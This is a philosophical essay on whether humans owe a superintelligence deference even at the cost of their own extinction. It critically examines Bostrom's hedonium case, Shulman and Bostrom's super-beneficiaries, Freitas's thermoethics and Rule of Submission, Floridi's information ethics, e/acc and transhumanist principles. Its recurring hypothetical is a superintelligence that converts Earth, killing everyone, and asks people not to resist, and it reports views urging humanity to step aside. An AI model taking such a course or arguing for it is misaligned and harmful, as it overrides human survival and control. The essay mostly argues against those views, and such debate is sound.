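# Whether Humans Owe a Superintelligence Deference at the Cost of Their Own Survival

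## The question and the five grounds offered for deference

The moral question is whether humans should give way to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than theirs, even if they would die as a result. It assumes that such a mind already exists. A few transhumanists, who want technology to carry minds beyond the limits of human biology, have answered that people should stand aside. Some philosophers have reached a similar answer by working out what a moral theory implies, often without wanting to endorse the result. Whether such a machine would try to kill anyone, and whether engineers could stop it, are separate questions.

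One example is enough to test most of the arguments. A superintelligence tells humanity that Earth's matter and energy would support far more good if it converted them to its own use. The conversion would kill every human. Its claim is true, and it asks people not to resist. This report calls this scenario the reference case.

The case is deliberately artificial. Because the machine's report is true, nobody can refuse on the ground that the machine is lying or has miscalculated, and people have a decision to make because the machine asks them. But the case doesn't define "good". It could mean pleasure, knowledge, complexity, or the interests of beings who count for more than we do, and the arguments for deference differ mainly in how they define it.

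Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it beat people in only one narrow domain. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect, and one person can do many things better than they can. A superintelligence could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

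This definition concerns performance. In an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch put to Bostrom a version that explicitly refers to "cognitive performance" across virtually all domains. A mind could meet either definition without feeling anything or having worthwhile aims. Bostrom allows for a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who argues for deference from the machine's happiness or moral standing therefore has to assume those properties separately, because neither definition includes them.

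The closest published case to the reference case is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines a machine built to do whatever is objectively right, and supposes that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Such a machine might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would then die, because running human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and give up the remaining hundred billion galaxies to hedonium, which he thinks would be nearly as good proportionally.

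Haggstrom doubts that the fraction matters, because the choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10²⁴ thriving beings would take the place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suspects that appealing to the fraction is as misguided as excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive, though he admits to sharing Bostrom's preference for the preserve. Earth is much smaller than a galaxy, so the fractional argument looks even stronger in the reference case, but Haggstrom's objection applies equally.

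Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep a galaxy for humans even if morality, on this theory, did not permit it, and he accepts that he therefore does not put acting permissibly above everything else. That concession is more important than the size of the preserve. A critic of deference can instead deny that anyone owes the sacrifice.

### What "deference" and "self-preservation" can mean

Deferring to a superintelligence might mean believing it. Philosophers use the term epistemic deference for accepting something because a better judge accepts it, as most patients do with a competent doctor. Bostrom argues that if reasoning and evidence can answer ethical questions, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than we do, and that we could delegate many decisions to it. He suggests, for example, asking it how we would have evaluated an outcome after thinking about it for a very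 long time with better memory and intelligence. This is a fairly modest kind of deference, because the standard is still an improved version of our own judgement. In the reference case, people already believe the machine but still have to decide what to do.

Deference might also mean obedience. To be owed obedience, the superintelligence would need practical authority, a right to be obeyed that makes its command itself a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets out the standard analysis of such a right, which comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the order creates a new duty. Hohfeld called this ability to change what others must do a power. Anyone over whom you lack this power has an immunity against you. A passenger who knows more about decks than the captain can give excellent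 advice, but the midshipman may ignore it without disobeying anyone. Philosophers of authority, including Joseph Raz and David Estlund, disagree about how far better judgement can give someone this power.

Deference might also mean handing over resources, which is the kind at issue in the reference case. It requires neither of the other two kinds, since a person can owe food to a starving stranger who gives no orders and has no special wisdom. Accepting authority also doesn't require handing over resources, because a city could accept a machine's authority over its traffic and still refuse to give it the planet.

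"Self-preservation" is just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it refers to a person's interest in staying alive, which is usually good for them. Larger interests can outweigh this one, so if survival is nothing more than an interest, deference is easy to argue for.

It can also name a permission. In Hohfeld's terms, you have a privilege to save yourself if you have no duty not to. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson starts from the thought that hardly anything in morality could be clearer than this permission, then asks what happens to it when saving your life means killing someone else. Refusal in the reference case need not kill anyone, since people would be keeping the matter and energy they already live on, though forcible resistance might go further.

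A right against others, which Hohfeld calls a "claim", differs from a permission. If I have a claim that you not kill me, you have a duty to me not to do it. A person can have a permission without a claim. In Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, everyone has an unlimited privilege of self-defence and no one has a claim against attack. Humans might likewise be free to fight a superintelligence for Earth but not be wronged by losing it.

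Lastly, survival can be a duty. The parent of a small child may be bound to stay alive for the child's sake. In *Xenology*, the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (1979) sets out a thermoethics that judges acts by whether they reduce the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe. He writes that every race holds its own order in trust for all living things and should do its utmost to preserve it. If people have a duty of this sort, they cannot give up their survival just because someone asks them to.

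### The five grounds

The first ground for deference, order, also comes from Freitas. Writing about contact with extraterrestrials, he proposes a "Rule of Submission", under which a race should willingly submit to the ordering acts of a more ordered race, provided the information gained exceeds the total entropy suffered. A superintelligence that organised matter better than we do would seem to qualify.

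The appeal to intelligence is probably the version most people have heard. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogues the reasons people give for not worrying about AI and lists this one as "Let the Smarter Beings Win". People who hold this view accept the danger and think that replacing humanity with more advanced sentient beings would be good overall. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is an added condition, because greater intelligence alone does not guarantee it. Yampolskiy names the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings.

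*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) presents the same idea sympathetically before rejecting it. On this view, resisting a better mind can seem parochial and selfish. Humanity has left the world full of injustice, the machines could hardly do worse, and it would be a relief to stop trying to repair it. Our poor record is a reason to think that someone else would have better judgement. The relief of surrender might explain why the idea attracts people, but it doesn't show that anyone owes deference.

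*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) supplies terms for two further grounds. A super-beneficiary derives well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency, much like what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utility monster". A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, where moral status is the standing that makes a being's interests count for their own sake. A super-beneficiary would get more out of a loaf of bread than you would, while a super-patient might get no more than you but its hunger would count for more. Shulman and Bostrom note that the second idea is more controversial, since some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

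The remaining ground is Bostrom's point about better judgement. None of the five, as it stands, says that humans should give up their lives.

| What the superintelligence has more of | Where the idea appears | What the argument still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Freitas | That people must increase the order of the universe even at the cost of their lives |
| Intelligence | Yampolskiy, reporting others | That a more intelligent being is entitled to what less intelligent beings live on |
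| Welfare | Shulman and Bostrom | That resources must go wherever they yield most welfare, whoever holds them now |
| Moral status | Shulman and Bostrom | That the claims of a higher being defeat a lower being's right to life |
| Judgement | Bostrom | That whoever judges better has a right to be obeyed, even about our deaths |

### From "better" to "owed"

A painting may be worth more than a sandwich, but that doesn't mean anyone owes the painting their sandwich. This is partly because nothing can be owed to a painting. An employer owes wages to an employee, but a painting has no one to whom a duty could be owed. This reason does not apply to a conscious superintelligence.

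Not all value creates an obligation. Suppose a stranger would enjoy your lunch much more than you will. Most people would not conclude that the lunch is his. If he is starving, many would say that you owe him some of it, but the reason is his need, which would count just as much if he took little pleasure in food. An argument can get from value to obligation, but it needs a premise about need, justice, or a duty to bring about the best outcome, and the recipient's superiority is not obviously any of these.

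Utilitarianism makes the best available outcome obligatory, whatever that outcome is. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if super-beneficiaries already exist, then on a simple utilitarian view, assuming that everyone complies, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They add that many ethical views deny this. Deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, often regard giving away your own possessions as admirable but not required, and giving away other people's as impermissible. On such a view, someone convinced by an argument for deference could give up their own share of Earth but not their neighbour's.

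Even an advocate who accepts utilitarianism cannot use it to complete all five arguments. Hedonistic utilitarians care about pleasure and suffering, so to them a highly ordered universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than an empty one. The arguments from order and intelligence therefore need their own bridging premises, which have far fewer defenders. "Deference" is also an odd name for the utilitarian duty, which is to produce the best outcome, even if that requires dismantling the superintelligence.

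Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. By their reckoning, this is about 99.99% as good as total surrender for someone who counts only total welfare, and from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything. In the reference case, the superintelligence asks for the whole of Earth, which rules out this compromise. A real superintelligence with access to other planets might have no reason to ask for so much, so the case may be a poor forecast.

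### Giving up a life, taking one, and resisting

Even if one of the missing premises were true, we would still not know whether people had a duty to give up their own lives, whether they had a duty not to resist being killed, or whether others merely had permission to kill them. An argument can establish one of these without establishing the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two justifications for harming someone. The first is that the person is liable to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it or, on a broader reading, that he has a duty to bear it, as people have a duty to bear their taxes. A murderous attacker is liable to defensive force, so he has no grounds for complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. The second is a lesser-evil justification, in which the victim keeps his right but others may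 override it to achieve a good substantially greater than the harm. In the usual example, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track, where it kills a workman.

Humans in the reference case look much more like the workman than the attacker. They attack no one by continuing to live in bodies whose atoms another being could put to better use, so liability seems ruled out unless one of the five grounds can establish a duty to bear the loss. The lesser-evil justification is harder to dismiss, because the case was described as one in which "far more good" would result, and that may well supply the disparity this justification requires. Many people also think that victims like the workman deserve compensation, and here no one would survive to receive it.

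But a permission to divert the trolley does not give the workman a duty to throw himself under it. It is less clear whether he must let it hit him. When the state demolishes houses to build a road, the owners' claim to compensation does not entitle them to stop the bulldozers by force, though nobody expects them to do the demolition themselves. Intuitions shift when lives are at stake. Many people think the workman may throw a grenade that would destroy the switch and kill the engineer. Uwe Steinhoff agrees. Jeff McMahan would forbid the grenade but allow the workman to jam the switch harmlessly, and Helen Frowe would forbid both. If Steinhoff is right, a superintelligence could be justified in taking Earth, and people could also be justified in refusing its request not to resist and fighting to keep the planet.

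## Freitas's thermoethics and other accounts of value based on entropy

Entropy measures how many ways the parts of a thing could be arranged without our noticing the difference. A deck of cards sorted by suit and number can be in only one order, while a shuffled deck could be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Physicists count arrangements of molecules in much the same way and write entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Disordered states vastly outnumber ordered ones, so a system left to itself drifts towards disorder. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Part of the system can still become more orderly if the rest becomes more disorderly by at least as much. A refrigerator, for example, lowers the entropy of the food inside it and raises the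 entropy of the kitchen by more.

Negentropy, short for negative entropy, is the amount by which a system's entropy falls below the highest it could have. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger made the idea famous in *What Is Life?* (1944), where he argued that organisms stay alive by feeding on it. It is closely related to information. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of arrangements a system might be in, so one bit of information corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Freitas treats order, information, complexity and negentropy as more or less the same thing, which causes many of the problems with his ethics.

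### From Fasan's metalaw to thermoethics

Freitas was looking for a law that could govern dealings between humans and aliens. His 1977 article, *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, recounts that the space lawyer Andrew Haley coined "metalaw" in 1956 for rules that could apply to our relations with any alien intelligence. The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan produced the most developed version in a 1970 book that set out eleven metalaws.

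Fasan's derivation, as Freitas reports it, rests on Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that everyone could adopt. Fasan assumed that alien races would be intelligent, conscious, free and capable of empathy, with at least a rudimentary will to live. He argued that a race with a will to live will not consider itself inferior. No race may consider itself superior either, because every other race could then do the same. All intelligent races therefore have equal rights. The claim about inferiority is doubtful, since plenty of people who want to live think others are more gifted than they are, but the conclusion depends mostly on the ban on claiming superiority.

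Fasan's code protects survival very strongly. He ranked his laws. The first bans demanding the impossible, and the second exempts a race from any rule if following it would amount to suicide. Even a race that has wronged another need not destroy itself to make up for the damage. Other laws entitle every race to living space and put the preservation of one race ahead of the development of another. Under this code, people in the reference case may refuse.

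Freitas thinks Kant's ethics has a faulty foundation because it sorts creatures into the rational and the non-rational, leaving no room for a kind of mind qualitatively higher than ours. He argues that the categorical imperative therefore cannot govern dealings between different orders of mind, any more than it can guide our dealings with beehives or termite mounds. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people, unlike termites, can consider a principle and ask whether everyone could act on it, and they would keep that ability if a far more capable mind appeared. Freitas would need to show both that there is a threshold above rationality and that crossing it cancels the moral standing of those who are only rational. He speculates about the first claim but gives no argument for the second.

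Having dropped Kant, Freitas starts from biology. Living things use a flow of energy to build order inside themselves, and he calls this a "natural law" for every living being. He bases the Principal Thermoethic on this law, under which all living beings should always act to minimise the total entropy of the universe, which he regards as the same as maximising its total negentropy. The standard is "cosmic, not local", so an act that destroys order in one place can be right if the universe ends up with more order.

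The physicist Robert Lindsay, whom Freitas quotes, had earlier proposed a more modest principle. Under his Thermodynamic Imperative, people should fight for more order in their environment, which a gardener or a librarian can do. Freitas asked for a reduction in entropy across the whole universe.

Freitas's next step is the Corollary of Negentropic Equality, according to which entities of equal negentropy have equal rights and responsibilities, and a more negentropic entity has greater rights and deeper responsibilities. He says that this follows directly from the Principal Thermoethic, because beings that create more order serve the mission of life better and are therefore "more ethical". The Corollary doesn't follow. If everyone ought to put out fires, a fire engine is more useful than a bucket, but it doesn't have rights as a result. Nor do we normally think that a more virtuous person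 has a stronger right to life. The Corollary needs a further premise, that those who serve a goal more effectively gain entitlements against those who serve it less effectively, and this is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

### The Canons and the rules about survival

Following the ecologist Eric Pianka, Freitas classifies interactions between two races as harming, leaving alone or benefiting. Harm destroys information, while benefit creates it. Leaving things alone lets order decay, because someone has to work to maintain it. He therefore recognises duties to avoid harming, to preserve and to create, and turns them into three Canons.

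Canon I says that a race should avoid acts that increase the disorder of another race. Canon II makes each race a trustee of its own order, as already described. Canon III says that a race should carry out acts that increase another race's order. The numbering is a ranking, so the duty to create applies only where creating neither destroys nor prevents preservation. Each Canon then yields more specific rules, and these are the ones that bear most directly on survival:

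| Rule | Canon | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic Defense | I | A race may defend itself against another's disordering acts if the defence costs less order than it saves |
| Biosphere Preference | I | Every race has a presumptive title to the biosphere it occupies |
| Preservation Preference | II | Preserving one race comes before developing another |
| Submission | III | A race should willingly submit to the ordering acts of a more negentropic race if the gain exceeds the entropy suffered |
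| Negentropication | III | Every race should do whatever is necessary to help beings of higher negentropy than itself to develop |
| Permissible Suicide | III | A race may commit a suicidal act if the universe gains more order than the act destroys locally |

The Negentropication Rule would require people to help build the superintelligence, so long as the higher Canons allowed it. Freitas differs most from Fasan in the rule about suicide, since Fasan's code never requires a race to destroy itself.

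Freitas applies the same approach to ordinary life in an earlier chapter. In his view, lying is wrong because it fills another mind with useless data, and sloth is wrong because it contributes no order. Murder is wrong unless it prevents a worse disturbance elsewhere, such as a mass murder. Having children is good in a thinly populated society but may not be in a crowded one, where too many people can break down the social system and destroy stored culture. In each case Freitas treats a person as a maker and carrier of information, and his objection to murder does not include what it takes from the person who dies.

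### The Sentience Quotient

The Rule of Submission applies only when the other race is "more negentropic", so Freitas needs a way to rank races. He uses the Sentience Quotient (SQ), which he defines in the 1979 book as the base-10 logarithm of the number of bits a being can process per second per kilogram of mass-energy it needs to do so. Each additional point therefore means ten times as much processing per kilogram. The theoretical maximum is about 50, based on a limit that the biophysicist Hans Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics.

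For humans, Freitas multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons by 10³ connections each and by 10³ bits per second, then divides by 10⁴ to allow for the brain's redundancy and by a body mass of 100 kilograms. The result is 10¹⁰ bits per second per kilogram, an SQ of 10. Trees have an SQ of 0. He speculates that a new form of awareness emerges roughly every ten points, with "reactivity" at 0, consciousness at 10, "communality" at 20 and three more forms above that.

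Five years later, in *Xenopsychology*, Freitas (1984) kept the ratio but calculated it from a single neuron, which he took to weigh 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and process 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. This puts humans at 13, because he no longer counted the rest of the body as part of the thinking machinery or allowed for redundancy.

| | 1979 book | 1984 article |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 13 |
| Plants | 0 | About −2 (Venus flytrap about 1) |
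| Computer built from superconducting Josephson junctions | 23 | 23 |
| Full scale | 0 to 50 | −70 to 50 |

The revision affects the moral argument. The ten-point step was modeled on the jump from plants to people, the only jump between forms of awareness that anyone has observed. In the article, that jump is about fifteen points. If the next one were also fifteen, the superconducting computer, ten points above us, would fall short of it. The book also unfairly favors the computer by comparing bare logic gates with a whole human body.

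SQ is also a poor measure of intelligence. It measures efficiency per kilogram, and on the 1984 figures honeybees, rotifers and humans all have roughly the same score. As Freitas concedes, a small or badly programmed brain with a high SQ could be very stupid. Conversely, a superintelligence that filled several warehouses and processed relatively few bits per kilogram could surpass us at every cognitive task and still have a lower SQ than a honeybee.

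### Trees, humans and other contacts

The case that matters most for deference is a meeting between races that use similar amounts of energy but differ by ten points of SQ. Freitas illustrates it with a human and a tree, which each use about 100 watts. The human reads a book a month, while the tree, by his comparison, takes in one word every 8,000 years.

Freitas gives the human a limited right to exploit the tree, because the better processor of information is presumably the better judge of how to increase order. The human must also act as a trustee and preserve the tree's order except where exploiting it would increase total order. The tree has a duty to submit voluntarily, but this duty has no effect in Freitas's example because a tree can neither submit nor refuse. It would affect humans facing a communal mind, and he says explicitly that this type of contact includes meetings between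 conscious and communal beings.

Freitas holds that exploiting another being requires a higher form of awareness, not just a high SQ. His example is Earth ten million years ago, when animals had SQs of around 10 but, in his view, no consciousness. Conscious visitors could have justifiably converted the planet to their own use, subject to the duties of a trustee. Once human consciousness appeared, "that justification evaporated". So before anyone in the reference case owes submission, someone must show that the machine has a higher kind of awareness, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open. Freitas nonetheless treats an SQ of 23 as suggestive by itself, and writes that once such computers exist "it may be time for humankind to step aside".

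Greater power alone does not justify colonisation either. In another scenario, a civilisation that commands the energy of a whole star visits one that is confined to its planet but just as sentient. Freitas condemns colonisation here. He argues that every race has a unique way of interpreting the world, and that colonisers who impose their own destroy something irreplaceable to make another copy of what they already have. They also have little excuse for taking an inhabited planet, since they could build one. When the two races are equal in both power and sentience, Freitas asks the visitor to respect the host's right of self-preservation and to grant only reasonable requests that are not lethal.

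Freitas doesn't work out the ethics of the scenario closest to the reference case, in which the visitors surpass us in both power and awareness. For a gap of one level, he mostly collects predictions about whether such beings would notice us, swat us or leave us alone, and says that our own treatment of animals makes him doubt that they would treat us any better. These predictions about their behavior don't establish whether we would owe them our planet. He suggests that contacts across even wider gaps may do the lesser race too much harm to be ethical.

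### Does thermoethics require human extinction?

Suppose that "good" in the reference case means order, that the machine has the higher form of awareness, and that converting Earth would leave the universe with more order than before. The Rule of Submission requires people to submit, but that rule falls under Canon III. Canon I forbids the machine to disorder another race, Canon II requires people to preserve what they hold in trust, and the Entropic Defense Rule lets them resist if resisting creates little enough disorder. If the Canons are ranked in the order they are written, extinction is forbidden, and people who quietly disabled the machine would be within their rights.

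This reading is hard to reconcile with the rules on submission and suicide, which both compare the order gained with the order lost. If no gain could justify a loss under Canons I and II, neither rule would apply in any case where it mattered. The carpenter would also be forbidden to cut down the tree. Freitas plainly doesn't want that, and even his informal version of Canon I requires us to avoid harming only "if it is at all possible".

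Freitas's argument for the ranking also supports less than he claims. He says that avoiding harm comes first because it is useless to create information while someone is destroying it. That is true when the destruction keeps pace with the creation. But if the destruction happens once and the creation continues for billions of years, the creation isn't futile, and his argument gives no reason to put avoiding harm first.

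Freitas's system is more consistent if the Canons are rules of thumb for carrying out the Principal Thermoethic, from which he derives them. People would then have to accept human extinction if it maximised order, because the Principal Thermoethic covers what beings should *always* do, and the word "permissible" in the rule about suicide would be too weak. On Freitas's figures, humans would fall far short of machines by this standard, since Josephson-junction computers with the mass of Earth would process nearly 10²⁶ times as much information as eight billion human nervous systems.

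Freitas leaves room for a less drastic answer in practice. A trustee may exploit the lesser race only as far as the increase in order requires, and a machine that could use Jupiter, with more than 300 times Earth's mass, could hardly justify starting with Earth. But under a maximising principle it would eventually use Earth too. The uniqueness of human culture might delay it further, but only if a file could not preserve what makes that culture unique. A computer scientist whom Freitas quotes at length imagines a machine society that takes along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, so that it could recreate people later if it had a reason to. Once the machine had made a good enough record, Canon II would protect the record rather than the people, who would then be duplicates.

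### What the physics allows

Freitas knew about the second law, and says that life can build order only with a flow of energy. The difficulty is what that flow does to the total. A resting human body gives off about 100 watts of heat. At a temperature of around 300 kelvin, it produces about

100 W ÷ 300 K ≈ 0.33 joules per kelvin, every second.

In an hour, a person produces about as much entropy as a kilogram of ice gains by melting. Dividing the entropy a person produces each second by k ln 2 gives about 3.5 × 10²² bits. Elsewhere the book estimates that a human body processes at least 10¹² bits per second. At 10¹² bits per second, the body produces about 35 billion bits of entropy for each bit it processes. Processing a bit also doesn't reduce the universe's entropy.

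The scale of these numbers creates a problem for any ethics that gives weight to culture. The reading rates Freitas gives for higher minds imply that the Library of Congress contains about 2.5 × 10¹³ bits. One person sitting quietly for one second produces entropy equivalent to more than a billion such libraries. If total physical entropy were the measure of value, the loss of every book ever written would be negligible compared with the heat from a single reader. A murder would also hardly count, because a body that has just died has nearly the same physical order as it had a minute earlier.

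A better thinker may also do worse on this measure. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least k ln 2 of entropy into the surroundings. A kilogram of machine with an SQ of 23 that erased a bit at every step would release at least 0.96 joules per kelvin each second, about 200 times as much as a kilogram of human. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get below this limit. Without reversible computing, an Earth-sized machine with the same SQ running at 300 kelvin would need more than four times the power output of the Sun. Usable energy would be much scarcer than matter, so SQ, which divides by mass, would measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Freitas gives the human and the tree 100 watts each, which means they produce entropy at the same rate, so their effect on total entropy can't explain why one ranks above the other.

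Defenders of living things can fairly reply that a forest adds little entropy, because the same sunlight would also turn into heat if it landed on bare rock. Waste comes from burning energy that could have stayed stored. But by that standard the largest nearby source of waste is the Sun, which sends nearly all its light into empty space. A strict follower of the Principal Thermoethic would take the Sun apart, if it could, and store the hydrogen. Everything that lives on sunlight would die, and the superintelligence would have to stay almost inactive so as not to use up the energy it had saved.

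Freitas cannot have meant that, and a better principle is available. Total entropy will rise whatever anyone does, so instead of trying to minimise it, we could use the limited supply of usable energy to build and sustain as much complex structure as possible. This principle is compatible with the second law, and under it a living person is no longer merely a source of heat.

The repair requires a separate definition of "complex structure." A perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy and very little complexity. A gas has high entropy but isn't complex in any interesting sense either. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, random noise carries the most information per symbol, because the next symbol is completely unpredictable. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proposed measuring what he called logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce an object from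 its shortest description. Logical depth distinguishes an organism from both a crystal and noise, but it isn't entropy, so a principle that relies on it gets no special authority from thermodynamics.

The repaired principle does not protect humans in the reference case either, because a superintelligence might well build more complex structure from each joule than we do. The Principal Thermoethic fails on physical grounds as Freitas wrote it, but an advocate of submission can still say that complexity is good and that a better builder of it should have our resources.

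### Why should order be good?

The deeper problem is the step from what life does to what living beings should do. Organisms, from roses to plague bacteria, maintain themselves by exporting entropy. Calling this the "mission" of life suggests that someone assigned it, but nobody did, and natural selection favours whatever reproduces. A person who decides to have no children or to spend the afternoon asleep has not failed in a biological duty.

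An advocate might argue instead that order is good because everything we value depends on it. Friendship, for example, needs brains, and brains need low entropy. But torture chambers and secret-police archives need low entropy too. Something can be necessary for every good thing without being good itself, as oxygen is. If two worlds had the same amount of complex structure, thermoethics would rank them equally even if people were contented in one and in constant agony in the other, which few of us could accept.

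Still, many people share the intuition behind this view. When the last speaker of a language dies, or a species that no human had ever seen disappears, the world seems poorer even if nobody suffers. This may be a reason to give complex and irreplaceable things some value of their own, but it is far from enough to show that such value is all that matters morally. And if uniqueness is what matters, a powerful machine has a reason to leave Earth as it is.

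*Value*, a chapter on the Information Philosopher website, also tries to base an ethics on entropy, but a more humane one. It accepts that the second law holds overall and that order grows only locally. Its first rule is to minimise the destruction of information, whether in ideas or in physical structures, and its second is to share knowledge as widely as possible. It imagines a panel of scientists settling moral dilemmas by calculating the entropy produced and weighing it against the information preserved. It judges thermonuclear weapons evil because they destroy structure faster than anything else we have made.

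The chapter's conclusions are much more favourable to people than Freitas's. It argues that each person can create new ideas and so has a right to the freedom, education and minimum standard of living needed to do it. But Information Philosopher also describes humans as the universe's highest creators of pure information, and a superintelligence would surpass us. People would keep their rights if these depend only on being able to create ideas, but if they depend on creating ideas better than anything else does, people would lose them, and a calculation that maximises information would favour the machine. People also have reasons to want freedom that do not depend on being the most creative. A measure that ranks beings by their output would also rank some humans above others, which is a reason to distrust it.

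### Floridi's information ethics

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi has developed the best-known ethical theory that uses the term "entropy", most fully in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). He holds that anything that exists can be described as an informational object, and by entropy he means the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of such objects, not the quantity physicists measure. A vandal who defaces a painting increases entropy in this sense even if the heat involved is negligible. The figure of 0.33 joules per kelvin therefore doesn't undermine Floridi's theory, and Freitas's calculations about bits don't support it.

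Floridi's theory has four laws. People ought not to cause entropy in the "infosphere", his word for the whole environment of informational objects. They ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote the flourishing of informational objects and of the infosphere as a whole. Breaking an earlier law is worse than breaking a later one. The order resembles that of Freitas's Canons in treating destruction as the worst wrong. But Floridi has no counterpart to the Rule of Submission, and he asks capable agents to act as stewards, so the most capable mind would have the heaviest duty of care.

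Critics have mostly objected that the theory assigns worth to too many things. If everything that exists has some worth, a heap of rubbish has a claim on us, and so does a computer virus. Floridi replies that this worth is minimal. We owe things respect by default, he says, but they can lose it when we have a good enough reason to change or destroy them. Critics also complain that he reduces people to packets of data. He answers that every description belongs to a level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which features to consider. An accountant can describe a family by its income without claiming that the family is nothing else, and an ethicist can describe people as informational objects while accepting that they are also conscious and free.

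These replies make the theory more plausible but less decisive. In *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?* (2008), Philip Brey argues that Floridi has given no convincing reason to think that everything has intrinsic value. Brey would keep the respect for many inanimate things but base it on their actual or possible value to persons. Replying that the intrinsic worth is small doesn't answer him, because he asks why there should be any. Calling that worth "overridable" also doesn't establish what overrides what, which is the difficulty in the reference case. Floridi's first law counts strongly against converting Earth, but if the machine replied that its infosphere would be incomparably richer, people would need a theory of their own importance that didn't rest on the minimal worth they share with rubbish.

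### Effective accelerationism

Freitas wanted intelligent beings to fight entropy, whereas effective accelerationism wants them to help increase it. This online movement, usually written e/acc, began in 2022 and argues for developing technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In its early statements, the movement cites work by the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside energy source can tend to form structures that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Followers of e/acc see life, markets and intelligence as later stages of this process and want people to advance it. They profess no special loyalty to biological life as the means of continuing it.

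Dissipating energy produces entropy, so e/acc seems to have reversed Freitas's principle. He says that intelligent life is good because it reduces the universe's entropy, while e/acc celebrates it as a particularly effective way of using up free energy. Yet both make very similar recommendations for more and greater intelligence, with no guarantee for humans. Since they start from opposite premises about entropy, their advice probably doesn't come from the thermodynamics. A liking for growth and intelligence would explain both positions. The transhumanist Max More expresses that preference more openly with his term "extropy", which he intended as a metaphorical opposite of entropy.

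A defender of e/acc can say that valuing order is compatible with valuing dissipation, because a local structure can become more ordered by dissipating more energy around it. The physics is correct, and hurricanes work this way. But England's proposal concerns which structures are likely to form under certain conditions. It doesn't imply that the universe has goals, or that an outcome is better because it is likely. Forest fires also dissipate a lot of energy, so dissipation is a strange thing to admire in a superintelligence.

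If the universe tended towards ever greater dissipation with or without us, nobody would need to give up anything to help it. People also act against natural tendencies, as when they dam a river because they want the water somewhere else. Someone might object that the superintelligence would do more with the energy than we could, but that objection depends on the value of what it would do, which we can't determine from the direction in which entropy increases.

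## Transhumanist claims that the most capable minds should inherit the future

In *Principles of Extropy*, Max More (2003) uses "extropy" for the extent of a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive to improve. He intends the word "only as a metaphor" for everything that contributes to our flourishing, not as a measurable physical quantity. So unlike Freitas, he does not give his readers a cosmic total to increase.

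More regards humans as a transitional stage between our animal past and a future of posthumans, who would have vastly greater capacities than people have now. His principles forbid asking people to stand aside for posthumans, though his view of humanity could easily lead to that request. He rejects coercing any mature, sound mind except in self-protection, even for the "good of the whole". He praises benevolence but says it does not oblige anyone to sacrifice their own interests. He also says rational people should accept no final intellectual authority. He allows people to join strict arrangements, such as a private community with many rules, provided they consent and can leave. Converting Earth would fail both conditions, because it would kill the people who had refused along with those who had agreed.

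This protection depends on taking the principles together, but More invites readers to accept or reject each one separately. Someone who kept Perpetual Progress, the principle that growth should have no bounds, and dropped Self-Direction would end up close to effective accelerationism. More opposes compulsion mainly because it breeds ignorance and destroys personal responsibility. That is a good reason to let people make their own mistakes, but it won't persuade someone who thinks better minds are about to replace people altogether.

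Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) explains why wanting posthumans needn't mean preferring them to us. He thinks we should explore ways of living that our biology puts out of reach, though we may be no better at imagining them than chimpanzees are at imagining philosophy. To show how such things could matter to us anyway, he uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them fully and were thinking as clearly as you could. Someone who has never heard music may already value it in this sense. The goods of a posthuman life could likewise be our values now, and helping people reach them would be a way of favouring human beings.

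Bostrom also considers a case in which someone could instantly and painlessly kill the whole human population and replace it with six billion similar people. He says we ought to resist this strongly, because six billion people would die against their will, and "Human beings are not disposable." For similar reasons, he objects to replacing people alive today with posthumans, and wants them to have the chance to become posthuman themselves.

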